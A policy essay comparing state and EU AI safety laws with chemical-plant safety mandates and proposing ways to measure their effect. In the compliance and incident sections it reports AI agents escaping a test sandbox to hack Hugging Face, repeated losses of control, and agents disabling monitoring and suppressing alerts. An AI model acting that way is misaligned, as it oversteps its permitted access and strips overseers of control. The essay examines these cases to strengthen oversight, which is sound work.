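New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois SB 315 impose similar core duties, and SB 315 also requires independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a category that includes large-scale manipulation. Its voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, a year after their duties began.

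| Duty | Where and from when | Did leading developers already do it? | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety framework | EU, August 2025; California, January 2026; New York, January 2027 | Yes | Analysis and disclosure |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU, August 2025 | Partly, for risks they chose | Analysis and risk reduction |
| Set measurable risk levels | EU code, August 2025 | Some did | Analysis |
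| Follow the published framework | California, January 2026 | They had said they would | Risk reduction, as far as the framework promises it |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model | California, January 2026 | Mostly, in system cards | Disclosure |
| Send officials summaries of risks from internal use | California, January 2026 | Apparently not as a routine | Disclosure to the state |
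| Report serious incidents | EU, August 2025; California, January 2026; New York, January 2027 | Sometimes | Disclosure to the state |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois, 2028 | Some outside testing, but less than a full audit | Outside checking |

Leading developers had already begun much of the work described in the table. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, helps explain why. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York and California both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement before their bills became law. The laws that passed were the ones closest to industry practice. Anthropic had published a model framework for legislators while they were debating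 the bills.

The laws will therefore probably change relatively little at the companies that helped shape them. But companies may have adopted some voluntary practices because they expected regulation, as chemical companies probably did before 1992. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. An evaluation that treated those frameworks as the voluntary baseline would underestimate the laws' effect.

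### The first disputes over compliance

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

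OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the same wording unambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes.

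This case appears to have led to no public finding or penalty, but it shows that the wording of a framework can now determine whether OpenAI has broken the law. OpenAI could previously treat a loosely worded promise as a matter of interpretation, but now it has a reason to write more precisely or promise less.

California's larger case against OpenAI uses different laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on the company in late September while continuing to monitor the wider industry, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests.

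Both claims rely on general laws that would apply without SB 53, although California's unfair competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. These remedies could matter more to OpenAI than a fine under SB 53. Even without any AI law, a developer would have had some legal reason to be careful, much as chemical plants were subject to OSHA's general duty clause before the PSM standard.

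OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had since strengthened. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### When test agents reached outside systems

The suit grew out of a July 2026 incident described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with the usual filters switched off. AI agents running on those models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with the test. Anthropic has also disclosed a containment failure, and KQED points out that other developers may have had failures they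 haven't disclosed.

OpenAI's framework covered part of this hazard. It tracked cyberattacks as a severe risk, and the company was running the test to measure that ability, but it did not apply the result to the test itself. Most published thresholds concern what a model could help somebody do after release, whereas this model could do damage before release, without anyone outside OpenAI having access to it. The Future of Life Institute's July report, which relied on evidence from before the incident, recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely, although the institute probably had broader uses in mind than a closed test.

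SB 53 also nominally covered the hazard. Since January, it has required a developer's framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight. The incident happened despite this requirement, but that is only weak evidence against the law, which was about six months old. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could have soundly analyzed disasters on that scale and still paid too little attention to a break-in at another company.

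The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a different kind of failure, in which OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. If that is right, the case resembles the Texas City refinery, where managers had warning of the danger from earlier releases from the same drum. Another analysis would have helped little, but a requirement that somebody stop the tests until the environment was secure might have helped much more.

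It is not entirely clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident. KQED concludes that it did not, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of evaluation. But the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. It exempts such behavior only during a test designed to bring it out, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. A court would have to decide whether the agents' conduct counted as deceiving OpenAI and whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

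The reporting gap matters because it keeps the state from learning from near misses. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that figure became public through a lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks.

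From 2027, California's emergency services office will publish a yearly anonymised summary of serious incidents, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). If most losses of control don't count as serious incidents under the law, the summary could be nearly empty after a year with dozens of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the individual reports may not be public. It also finds that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, although they are among the people most likely to notice a badly run test.

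### Four views of the laws

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose a safety plan and be honest about it. On this view, the law mostly codifies existing practice. CSIS broadly agrees about the law's content, but sees its modest requirements as a reason such laws can pass. The closest industrial evidence comes from Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Researchers detected no effect when certification became compulsory for companies already in the programme. That result was imprecise, and the association involved had never expelled a member for breaking the rules. California's attorney general has stronger enforcement powers than the association did, though he may not use them.

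Supporters reply that a law binds the companies that would otherwise do less. The California legislature gave this reason in the bill, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, still considers the law meaningful. The neighbouring pipelines in West Virginia support this argument, because the operator neglected only the line that the mandate did not cover.

The weaker AI developers so far provide less support for mandates. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the period in which SB 53 took effect. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last although the EU's rules had applied for most of a year. These grades don't measure legal compliance, and the Commission could not yet issue fines when the experts collected their evidence. Still, it would be optimistic to expect a developer with no interest in hazard analysis to do it well once a law requires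 it. Similarly, under EPA's Audit Policy, facilities with poor records showed no clear improvement after promising to audit themselves.

A California law may also not reach some of the developers with the most room to improve. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published frameworks and are based in China, and the institute thinks their grades mostly reflect national regulation there. SB 53 applies only to developers that meet its thresholds, and it could be hard to enforce against a company abroad that does meet them.

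Brundage and colleagues think that disclosure cannot create justified trust without independent audits, because much of the important information is confidential and outsiders would need expert help to interpret it even if it were disclosed. Evidence from industry supports looking beyond documents. California workplace inspections that cited employers only for lacking a written programme had no visible effect on injuries, and an auditor who only confirms that a framework exists would be repeating that kind of inspection.

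Audits are not certain to work either. The companies in Responsible Care paid its auditors, and daily inspection of American meat plants did not produce complete hazard analyses. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and recommend giving auditors deep access to private information, making them disclose financial ties to the developer and creating a body to check the auditors. Illinois will be the first test of compulsory audits, but the test's value will depend on whether auditors can examine what staff do as well as what they write.

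Some people want governments to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order requiring developers to prove such models safe before release. The order it issued in June set up only voluntary testing. That month the government instead used export controls to restrict access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered Fable's suspension within days of its release.

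There is little industrial evidence on blocking powers of this kind. Under the American meat rule, a plant that kept failing Salmonella tests risked losing the inspectors it needed to operate, and Salmonella appeared to fall. But the government had a standard laboratory test for Salmonella. Regulators have no equally direct way to measure whether an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so they could block safe models or approve dangerous ones.

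The Trump administration's main concern is cost. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and a later order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 looks cheap compared with the PSM standard, which required plants to study thousands of processes from scratch. A developer can satisfy the public reporting duty with the system card it already publishes, and companies below the revenue threshold are exempt from most of the requirements.

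I think the stronger objection is that a company that faces a penalty for breaking its framework has a reason to make the framework vague, especially if it can revise the text whenever a promise becomes inconvenient. OSHA faced a similar problem when it considered forcing plants to carry out every recommendation. The Future of Life Institute has asked the top four developers for more measurable thresholds. These would make the frameworks easier to enforce, but under SB 53 the developers who agree would also take on the most legal risk. The EU code deals with this better because it asks every signatory for measurable risk levels.

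Overall, the industrial evidence supports enforcing developers' promises more than it supports asking for longer documents, and it gives only modest support to outside audits. The leading developers already have frameworks, so publication requirements are unlikely to change much at those companies, except by making broken promises easier for outsiders to notice.

### Where the comparison with industry fails

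OSHA expected its 1992 rule to cover almost 25,000 establishments, while METR found only twelve published AI frameworks. One developer's decision can therefore change the industry's record, and an average effect across firms would mean little. However, regulators could examine every leading developer in depth with a modest team of specialists, much as British inspectors spend months of working time at a single refinery. It would be hard to hire people who understand the models well enough, because developers compete for the same people.

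AI models also change much faster than chemical plants. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework and a new report with each major model. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. If a law copied the five-year cycle for PHAs, its approvals would still be in force after developers had replaced the systems they covered.

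Chemical engineers had used HAZOP for years before the PSM standard, but AI developers are still working out their methods, as OpenAI's substitute tests for independence illustrate. Only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to drawing out a model's full ability. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, this lack of settled methods favours letting firms plan for their own risks. It also leaves regulators with little basis for judging those plans, whereas OSHA could compare a plant's study with what experienced engineers elsewhere would have done.

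The size of a possible disaster is also harder to estimate for AI. The contents of a chemical plant's largest vessel set a limit on EPA's worst-case calculation. A model that people can use over the internet, or a stolen copy of one, has no comparable limit.

The most basic difference from industrial plants is that some AI hazards involve someone trying to defeat the safeguards. A person trying to make a weapon may try thousands of requests until one gets through. A year without misuse could mean that the safeguards work or that no capable attacker has tried yet. Publishing the full analysis could help an attacker, so SB 53 lets developers redact details for public safety. This leaves neighbours, customers and researchers with less to check.

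An AI agent may also interfere with its own safeguards. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's suit cites a report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The level indicator at Texas City gave a false reading because nobody had maintained it, but an engineer who lists monitoring as a safeguard for an AI agent also has to consider whether the agent could switch it off. HAZOP teams have never had to consider that possibility for equipment such as cooling pumps.

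## How the effect of a mandate could be measured

Several of the studies described so far produced estimates too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Researchers planning a new study can calculate in advance how many accidents it would need to produce a more precise estimate. If the mandate mostly covers firms that already perform hazard analyses, the study would usually need more accidents than the industry has.

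### How many accidents a study needs

Suppose a researcher compares two equal groups of plants over the same years, one under a mandate and one not. The group without the mandate averages *N* accidents. The mandate cuts accidents by a share *d*, so the group under it averages *N*(1 − *d*). If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The difference between the two counts then averages *dN*, with a standard deviation of √(*N*(2 − *d*)).

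By convention, a gap is significant if chance alone would produce one that large, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. That takes 1.96 standard deviations. For 80 percent of studies to pass this test, the average gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for *N* gives

**N = 7.85 × (2 − d) / d²**

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

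The plants that Kleindorfer and colleagues followed averaged 0.109 accidents with reportable consequences in the five years before their first filing. EPA's figures for 2016–2020 imply an average of about 0.042 per plant.

| Cut in accidents | Accidents needed in the comparison group | Plants needed in each group, at the earlier rate | Plants needed in each group, at the 2016–2020 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
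| 50% | 47 | 430 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 350 | 3,240 | 8,500 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 13,700 | 36,000 |
| 5% | 6,100 | 56,000 | 147,000 |

EPA's register held about 11,740 plants in 2020. At the earlier accident rate, a study of a little over half of them could have detected a 20 percent cut in accidents. At the more recent rate, it would need 17,000 plants, more than the register held. Even a study of every registered plant could not detect a 5 percent cut at either rate, and a mandate achieved roughly that cut in the earlier example where most plants already analysed their hazards.

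Studying only the most dangerous plants helps, but there are too few of them to detect a 20 percent cut in accidents. Refineries and chemical manufacturers had about 12.5 accidents per 100 plants in 2016–2020. At that rate, each group would need about 2,800 plants, and the register has only about 1,600 such plants in total.

A study would need even more plants than the table shows, because accidents cluster at certain plants. In the first round of filings, the 338 plants that reported more than one accident made up 2.2 percent of the register but had 56 percent of the accidents. If one group happens to include a few more of these plants, its accident total rises for reasons unrelated to the law. The variance in accidents per plant was about 2.8 times the mean, whereas the two would be equal in a Poisson distribution. The number of plants needed grows by about the same factor, from the 3,240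 in the table to about 9,000.

Following the same plants before and after the law takes effect reduces this problem, because accident-prone plants tend to stay accident-prone. But a difference-in-differences study compares four counts instead of two, and each adds noise. Even without clustering, detecting a 20 percent cut with this design requires about 670 accidents in the comparison group in each period.

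A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence. If the law cut accidents by a fifth, two groups of 500 plants at the earlier rate would average about 55 accidents without the law and 44 with it, and four out of five such studies would report no significant effect. The remaining one in five would overstate the effect, because a significant result requires roughly 60 accidents against 40. A study can have many records and still be small in this sense if it includes few accidents. Li and colleagues had 21,741 yearly observations of chemical facilities, but only 150 accidents.

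### Finding plants to compare

Adjusting for recorded differences between plants is unlikely to be enough to isolate the effect of a mandate. In the first filings, plants under the PSM standard had a much higher risk of accidents than other plants. Kleindorfer and colleagues report that the plants' size and the quantity of chemicals they held explained only about half of the difference. The rest presumably reflects dangers that the filings don't record. Four other study designs could measure the effect more accurately.

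| Design | Records it needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Compare plants by how much they did before the law | A survey of earlier practice, and each plant's accidents before and after | Without the law, accidents would have followed the same trend at plants that did a lot and plants that did little |
| Compare plants just above and just below a quantity threshold | Quantities held before anyone proposed the law, and accidents on both sides | Plants did not choose their side |
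| Start the law on different dates for different plants | Accidents by start date | Plants with a later date have not begun to prepare |
| Choose plants for inspection or audit by lottery | The list of plants in the lottery, the draw, and the visits that followed | Inspectors stuck to the draw |

The survey design compares plants by how much the law required them to change. Plants that did no hazard analysis had to change the most, and plants that already met every requirement didn't have to change at all. If the law works, accidents should fall most at the plants that had to change the most. A weakness of this design is that plants with poor practice might have caught up without the law.

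A less obvious weakness of the dose comparison, but a more important one here, is that it leaves out the law's effect on firms that already did full analyses, which is the effect in dispute. Suppose accidents fall by 30 percent at plants that did nothing before the law and by 10 percent at plants that already did full analyses. The dose comparison attributes the 20-point difference to the law and treats the 10 percent as a decline that would have happened anyway. But the law may have caused part of that 10 percent by improving the work of firms that already complied. To measure that part, the study also needs plants outside the law that were doing full analyses voluntarily.

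The survey should measure what plants did without considering their accident records. In testimony to Congress, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine (2012) used OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs to show how considering those records can mislead. A workplace can join only if its injury rate is below its industry's average. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. Members will then appear to have improved after adopting the methods. A fair study would count every firm that adopted them, including those that never qualified.

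Researchers could compare plants just above and just below a mandate's threshold, because a plant with 10,100 pounds of a chemical should be much like one with 9,900. But according to Kleindorfer and colleagues, many plants cut their stocks to escape the RMP rule, and these may have included a disproportionate number whose managers saw no point in spending more on process safety. Plants with careless managers would then be concentrated just below the threshold, which would make the law look effective. Grouping plants by the stock they held before the rule was proposed avoids this problem, but plants also differed in how they calculated their stocks.

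Accidents near the threshold are also rare. Plants with low hazard scores had less than a 4 percent chance of any accident in five years, so detecting a 20 percent cut would take on the order of 9,000 plants on each side of the threshold. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to plants with small stocks, not to refineries.

Staggered start dates are more promising if a regulator chooses them well. The American meat rule started with the largest plants, which differ from small ones in many ways. A regulator could instead randomly choose which plants in each size class start this year and which start in three years. Every plant would eventually have to comply, and inspectors would have a manageable workload. However, plants with late dates may still prepare early. Researchers should compare each new group only with plants that haven't started, since those that started earlier may still be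 improving.

### Inspections by lottery

Few governments would randomly exempt plants from a safety law. But no regulator can inspect every workplace each year, so choosing which ones to inspect by lottery does little harm to anyone.

California's workplace regulator, Cal/OSHA, ran such a lottery in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 firms that it chose with 409 that it did not. They paired each chosen firm with the one closest in number of employees from the same industry and region. All the firms had a single site and at least ten workers.

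Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. The benefit lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or firms' chances of survival, though the estimates do not rule out modest effects in either direction.

Levine called this design the "gold standard" for evaluation, but the US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list of firms in the lottery, so they built a comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms to visit, and a few they skipped may have ended up among the controls. The department still thought the inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries, because the two groups had similar injury records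 and trends beforehand.

The same team then studied a federal lottery with proper records. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, summarizes it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Between 2001 and 2010, 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates entered OSHA's lottery for inspections. Those that OSHA chose had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

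OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the workplaces chosen in the draw, and within three years it had also inspected 24 percent of those not chosen. Adjusting for the missed inspections raises the estimate from 3 percent to 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Dividing the 3 percent by the difference between the two shares, 56 percentage points, gives about 5 percent, although Arnold Ventures warns that the later inspections make such corrections difficult.

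*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect for the programme, 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the difference may come from the longer period and a fuller correction for visits to the comparison group. The researchers had fixed the method behind the 3 percent estimate before they saw the results, so there is little reason to suspect that they picked the most favourable of several analyses.

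If 0.8 injuries is 4 percent, each workplace in the trial had about 20 serious injuries in four years, while the average plant in the Wharton–EPA study had about 0.1 chemical accidents in five years. With that many injuries, a 3 percent fall would have been easy to detect if the injuries were independent, but the result was borderline, presumably because injury rates vary so much between workplaces. Because chemical accidents are so rare, even a trial that chose plants by lottery would need to measure a more frequent outcome.

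Inspections also differ from mandates. The law already applied to every workplace in both studies, and what varied was whether an inspector came. Levine points out that the method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces, or the effect of rules that employers follow whether or not anyone visits. Firms that would analyse their hazards voluntarily would largely follow a mandate without a visit.

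A lottery could test types of enforcement very well. A regulator could randomly divide plants that have a PHA on file into three groups. Inspectors would read the documents at the first group, pick ten recommendations marked as closed and check the equipment at the second, and leave the third alone. California's experience suggests that only the equipment checks would help, but that evidence did not come from a random comparison.

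### When the law changes the counting

A new safety law often changes how many accidents people report. In 2012, when Türkiye passed an occupational safety law, employers reported 627 injuries per 100,000 workers. By 2019 they reported 2,864, according to *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law*, which estimates an immediate jump of 584 followed by a steady climb. The law is unlikely to have made work more than four times as dangerous, so most of the rise probably came from better reporting. Even a smaller increase in reporting could easily hide a real fall in accidents.

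The effect of a mandate is best measured with injury data whose reporting the mandate doesn't change. Levine, Toffel and Johnson used workers' compensation claims because OSHA inspectors often find incomplete injury logs and make firms complete them, which can make an inspection appear to increase injuries. Claims data are also incomplete, but an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file a claim.

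When no single source records every accident, a researcher can check one source against another. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared employers' reports to OSHA with records from Michigan's 134 hospitals, matching cases by the worker's name, the company, the date and the type of injury.

Comparing plants' injury reports with hospital records can reverse a result. Suppose that plants report half of the injuries in hospital records before a law and 80 percent afterwards. Reported injuries rise 44 percent, from 50 to 72 a year, but dividing each figure by its reporting rate gives a fall from 100 to 90. The correction is valid only if plants report injuries missing from the hospital records at the same rate as those in them, which is doubtful for minor injuries. For chemical releases, records of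 fire service call-outs and insurance claims could be used instead.

Plants sometimes report accidents that had no consequences, although the RMP rule doesn't require it. If plants were becoming less willing to report accidents, these optional reports should be among the first to disappear. They made up 23 percent of all reported accidents in both rounds of filings, which is weak evidence that plants had not become less willing to report. However, some of them may be accidents that plants reported before they knew the consequences.

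### Warning signs

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so studies that count them could in principle be much smaller. However, a rise in reported near misses can mean that a plant has become more dangerous or that its workers have become more willing to report them. Automatic instrument records are better because they do not depend on workers' willingness to report. A control system can log each time a relief valve opens, a level passes its limit or an automatic shut-off trips.

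An indicator like this is worth using only if it predicts accidents, which can be hard to establish. For example, Elliott and colleagues found that plants with a serious chemical accident had everyday injury rates 24 percent lower than other plants, mostly because of the type of plant. Poultry processors have many injuries and relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and larger stocks. After the researchers adjusted for the hazard on site, they found no significant relationship. But only 53 of the plants had a serious accident, so the study could have missed a useful one.

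Elliott and colleagues also cite a safety survey whose scores closely matched injury rates at 12 facilities. The comparison was a good test of the survey as a guide to everyday injuries, but it didn't test whether the survey predicts explosions.

Testing an indicator takes fewer plants than testing a mandate, because accident rates should differ greatly between plants that score well and badly on a good indicator. Suppose the worse half of plants on some measure, such as overdue tests of safety equipment, has twice the accident rate of the better half. By the formula above, about 50 accidents in the worse half would be enough to detect that difference. At the 2016–2020 accident rate, this would require following about 1,700 plants for five years, and more to allow for clustering. Regulators could start with the plants they already oversee.

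Even an indicator that has been shown to predict accidents can stop predicting them once a law rewards firms for improving it. For example, a plant can reduce its number of overdue tests by carrying them out or by doubling the permitted interval between them. Researchers would have to keep checking whether the indicator predicts accidents under the new rules.

### Scoring the analyses

Researchers can also measure the quality of the hazard analyses directly. They take a random sample of analyses from before and after a law, from both plants it covers and plants it doesn't, and remove names and dates. Engineers who don't know which group each analysis came from then study the same part of each process themselves and score the original for hazards it missed and safeguards it relied on too much. At least two teams should score some of the same analyses to check how closely they agree.

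A separate reviewer visits the plants to find out what happened to the recommendations from the hazard analyses. A signature does not prove that a recommendation was carried out, as the relief valve study at Texas City showed. If an analysis recommended a switch, for example, the reviewer checks that it was installed and watches a test of it.

These measurements need far less data than accident counts do. About 175 analyses in each group would be enough to detect a moderate improvement in the average score (0.3 standard deviations). If a law raised the share of recommendations that plants actually carried out from 60 to 75 percent, about 150 recommendations in each group would be enough to detect the change, but more would be needed if each plant supplied several. An ordinary research budget would cover either study.

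Scores like these show whether firms that already performed hazard analyses improved under the mandate (the change from *q* to *q′* in the earlier formula), but not how many accidents the improvement prevented. Measuring that would require a study of whether plants with better scores have fewer accidents, much like the test of an indicator.

Blinding will be imperfect, because engineers can often tell when a hazard analysis was written for an inspector, and they may guess its date from the software or the layout. It would help if someone else copied the hazards, safeguards and recommendations into a standard form and the engineers scored only that.

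Employers must keep their PHAs for the life of the process, so some plants may still have the earlier studies that OSHA accepted in place of new ones under its 1992 rule. These studies would make voluntary practice look better than it was, since OSHA accepted only those that met its requirements. Comparing them with the same plants' first compulsory studies could still show whether plants that were already doing good analyses improved.

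### Measuring the effect on AI developers

Frontier AI developers are too few to compare using accident statistics, and most of the leading ones are subject to the same laws. Comparing states whose laws took effect on different dates doesn't help either, because a developer is unlikely to run one safety programme for California and another for New York.

But a developer trains several models a year and runs agents for a great many hours, so the useful comparisons are between models, tests and periods within one company. Four measures seem practical.

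| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that the developer missed | An outside team analyses the same model without seeing the developer's analysis | A weak or poorly informed team finds little |
| Recommendations closed | Count only fixes that an outsider has tested, by severity and age | The developer's staff recommend less |
| Changes to releases | Compare the plan before the risk assessment with what the company did | The company pads its schedule, or delays for commercial reasons |
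| Incidents per unit of exposure | Divide losses of control by hours of agent use, and misuse by number of conversations | Better monitoring finds more incidents |

A fair count of missed hazards requires the developer to deposit its own analysis before the outside team starts. A separate panel then merges the two lists and removes false alarms. If the outside team finds 30 real hazards and 24 were already on the developer's list, the developer found 80 percent of them. With only 30 hazards, though, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60 and 90 percent. Detecting a trend would require data from several models.

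Besides access to the finished model, the outside team needs to see how the company trains its models and allocates computing power, read records of its safety decisions and interview staff, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also want auditors to choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's. This improves the audit but makes results harder to compare over time, because a change in the results may come from a change in the tests. Auditors could repeat a small fixed set of tests each time and spend the rest of their effort wherever they like.

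A trusted group inside the company could also plant faults on purpose, without telling the staff who assess risks. For example, it could leave a gap in a harmless copy of a test environment, or train a small model to hide an ability. The proportion of these faults that the staff find is a direct measure of how well the analysis works, because the group knows which faults it planted. The group would have to keep changing the kinds of fault it plants, because staff will get better at finding the ones it tends to use.

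The share of recommendations closed should always be published with the number of missed hazards, which would reveal when a developer has raised its share by making only a few easy recommendations. A developer that makes five easy recommendations and completes them all scores 100 percent, while one that makes fifty and completes forty scores 80.

For releases, the company would record its planned date and safeguards before the risk assessment, and its decision and reasons afterwards. If assessments never change the plans, either the models have been safe or nobody is acting on the results. Checking what the company did after bad results would help show which. A company isn't using the analysis if a test result crosses the company's own threshold and it still releases on the planned date with the planned safeguards.

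Incidents should be measured relative to how much agents are used, because their use is growing so fast. If losses of control rise from 40 to 80 while agent-hours rise from 1 million to 10 million, the rate has fallen from 40 per million hours to 8. The lower rate doesn't show that people are safer, since the total has doubled and a more capable agent can do more damage in each incident. The total and the rate should both be public, with separate rates for models of different ability.

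AI developers that keep their agents' logs can run this year's monitoring software over last year's activity to see how much of a rise in recorded incidents is real and how much comes from better detection. Chemical plants lack this advantage because they can't measure past operations with newer instruments.

OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California, so there might be enough incidents to detect an effect. By the formula above, about 50 incidents in the earlier period are enough to detect a halving of the rate if exposure stays the same. But one badly configured environment can cause dozens of incidents at once, and researchers would have to count those as a single failure.

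Audits could produce useful comparisons if their timing or depth were sometimes chosen at random. Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. This makes sense for safety, but it makes the effect of a review harder to measure, because incidents tend to fall after an unusually bad month even without an audit. A regulator could add unannounced reviews on random dates, or draw lots to decide which models get a deep audit and which a basic one. The results would show what deeper audits add, and could show whether a developer's work improves when outsiders are likely to check. They would not show what the developer would have done without any law.

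Another partial comparison is between risks a law covers and risks it leaves out. California's law covers only very large catastrophes. If a developer's analysis of those improves after 2026 while its analysis of smaller cyberattacks stays the same, the law is a plausible reason. The same staff often work on both, so the analysis of smaller risks would probably improve somewhat too, and the comparison would then understate the law's effect.

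### What to record before a law takes effect

Most of these studies are impossible unless somebody keeps the right records from the start.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Which firms analyse their hazards, since when and how | An estimate of the voluntary baseline |
| A random sample of existing analyses, with their recommendations | Blind scoring later |
| At least five years of accidents, under a definition that will not change | A comparison before and after |
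| The same accidents in a second source, such as hospital or insurance records | A correction for changes in reporting |
| Hours worked, output and quantities of hazardous material | Rates instead of totals, and comparisons near a threshold |
| One identification number for each site in every government database | Links between the records |

The last of these can be difficult. Elliott and colleagues had to match plants between EPA and OSHA records by name and address, and they could link 922 of the 3,201 plants that should have been in both.

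The records also have to include firms that the law won't cover. In 1999, soon after the first risk management plans were due, Congress exempted flammable substances that sites used as fuel or held for retail sale as fuel. Kleindorfer and colleagues report that this removed about half of the sites EPA had expected to regulate. Some of these tens of thousands of sites had presumably already prepared for the rule. The exempt sites might have served as a comparison group for similar sites that stayed under the rule, but they had no duty to file accident histories, so the RMP database can't show what happened at them.

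If a regulator uses a lottery, it should keep a list of all the entrants, not only the winners. Such a list would have avoided the main weakness of the California study. The regulator should also publish the planned analysis before the results come in.

Researchers should survey existing practice before the government publishes a draft law, because firms start to prepare once they see one. Firms will answer more honestly if the regulator never sees individual replies. A statistics office or a university could hold the replies, under a legal guarantee that nobody can use them for enforcement. Firms will still exaggerate, so the researchers should read a sample of the analyses that firms claim to have done.

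It is too late to collect a proper baseline for California's AI law, but developers probably still have dated risk assessments, release plans and agent logs from 2025, and the state could ask them to preserve these records before they are routinely deleted. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so a baseline could be collected there in 2027. It would be imperfect because developers already know the audits are coming, but it would be much better than what OSHA had in 1992.
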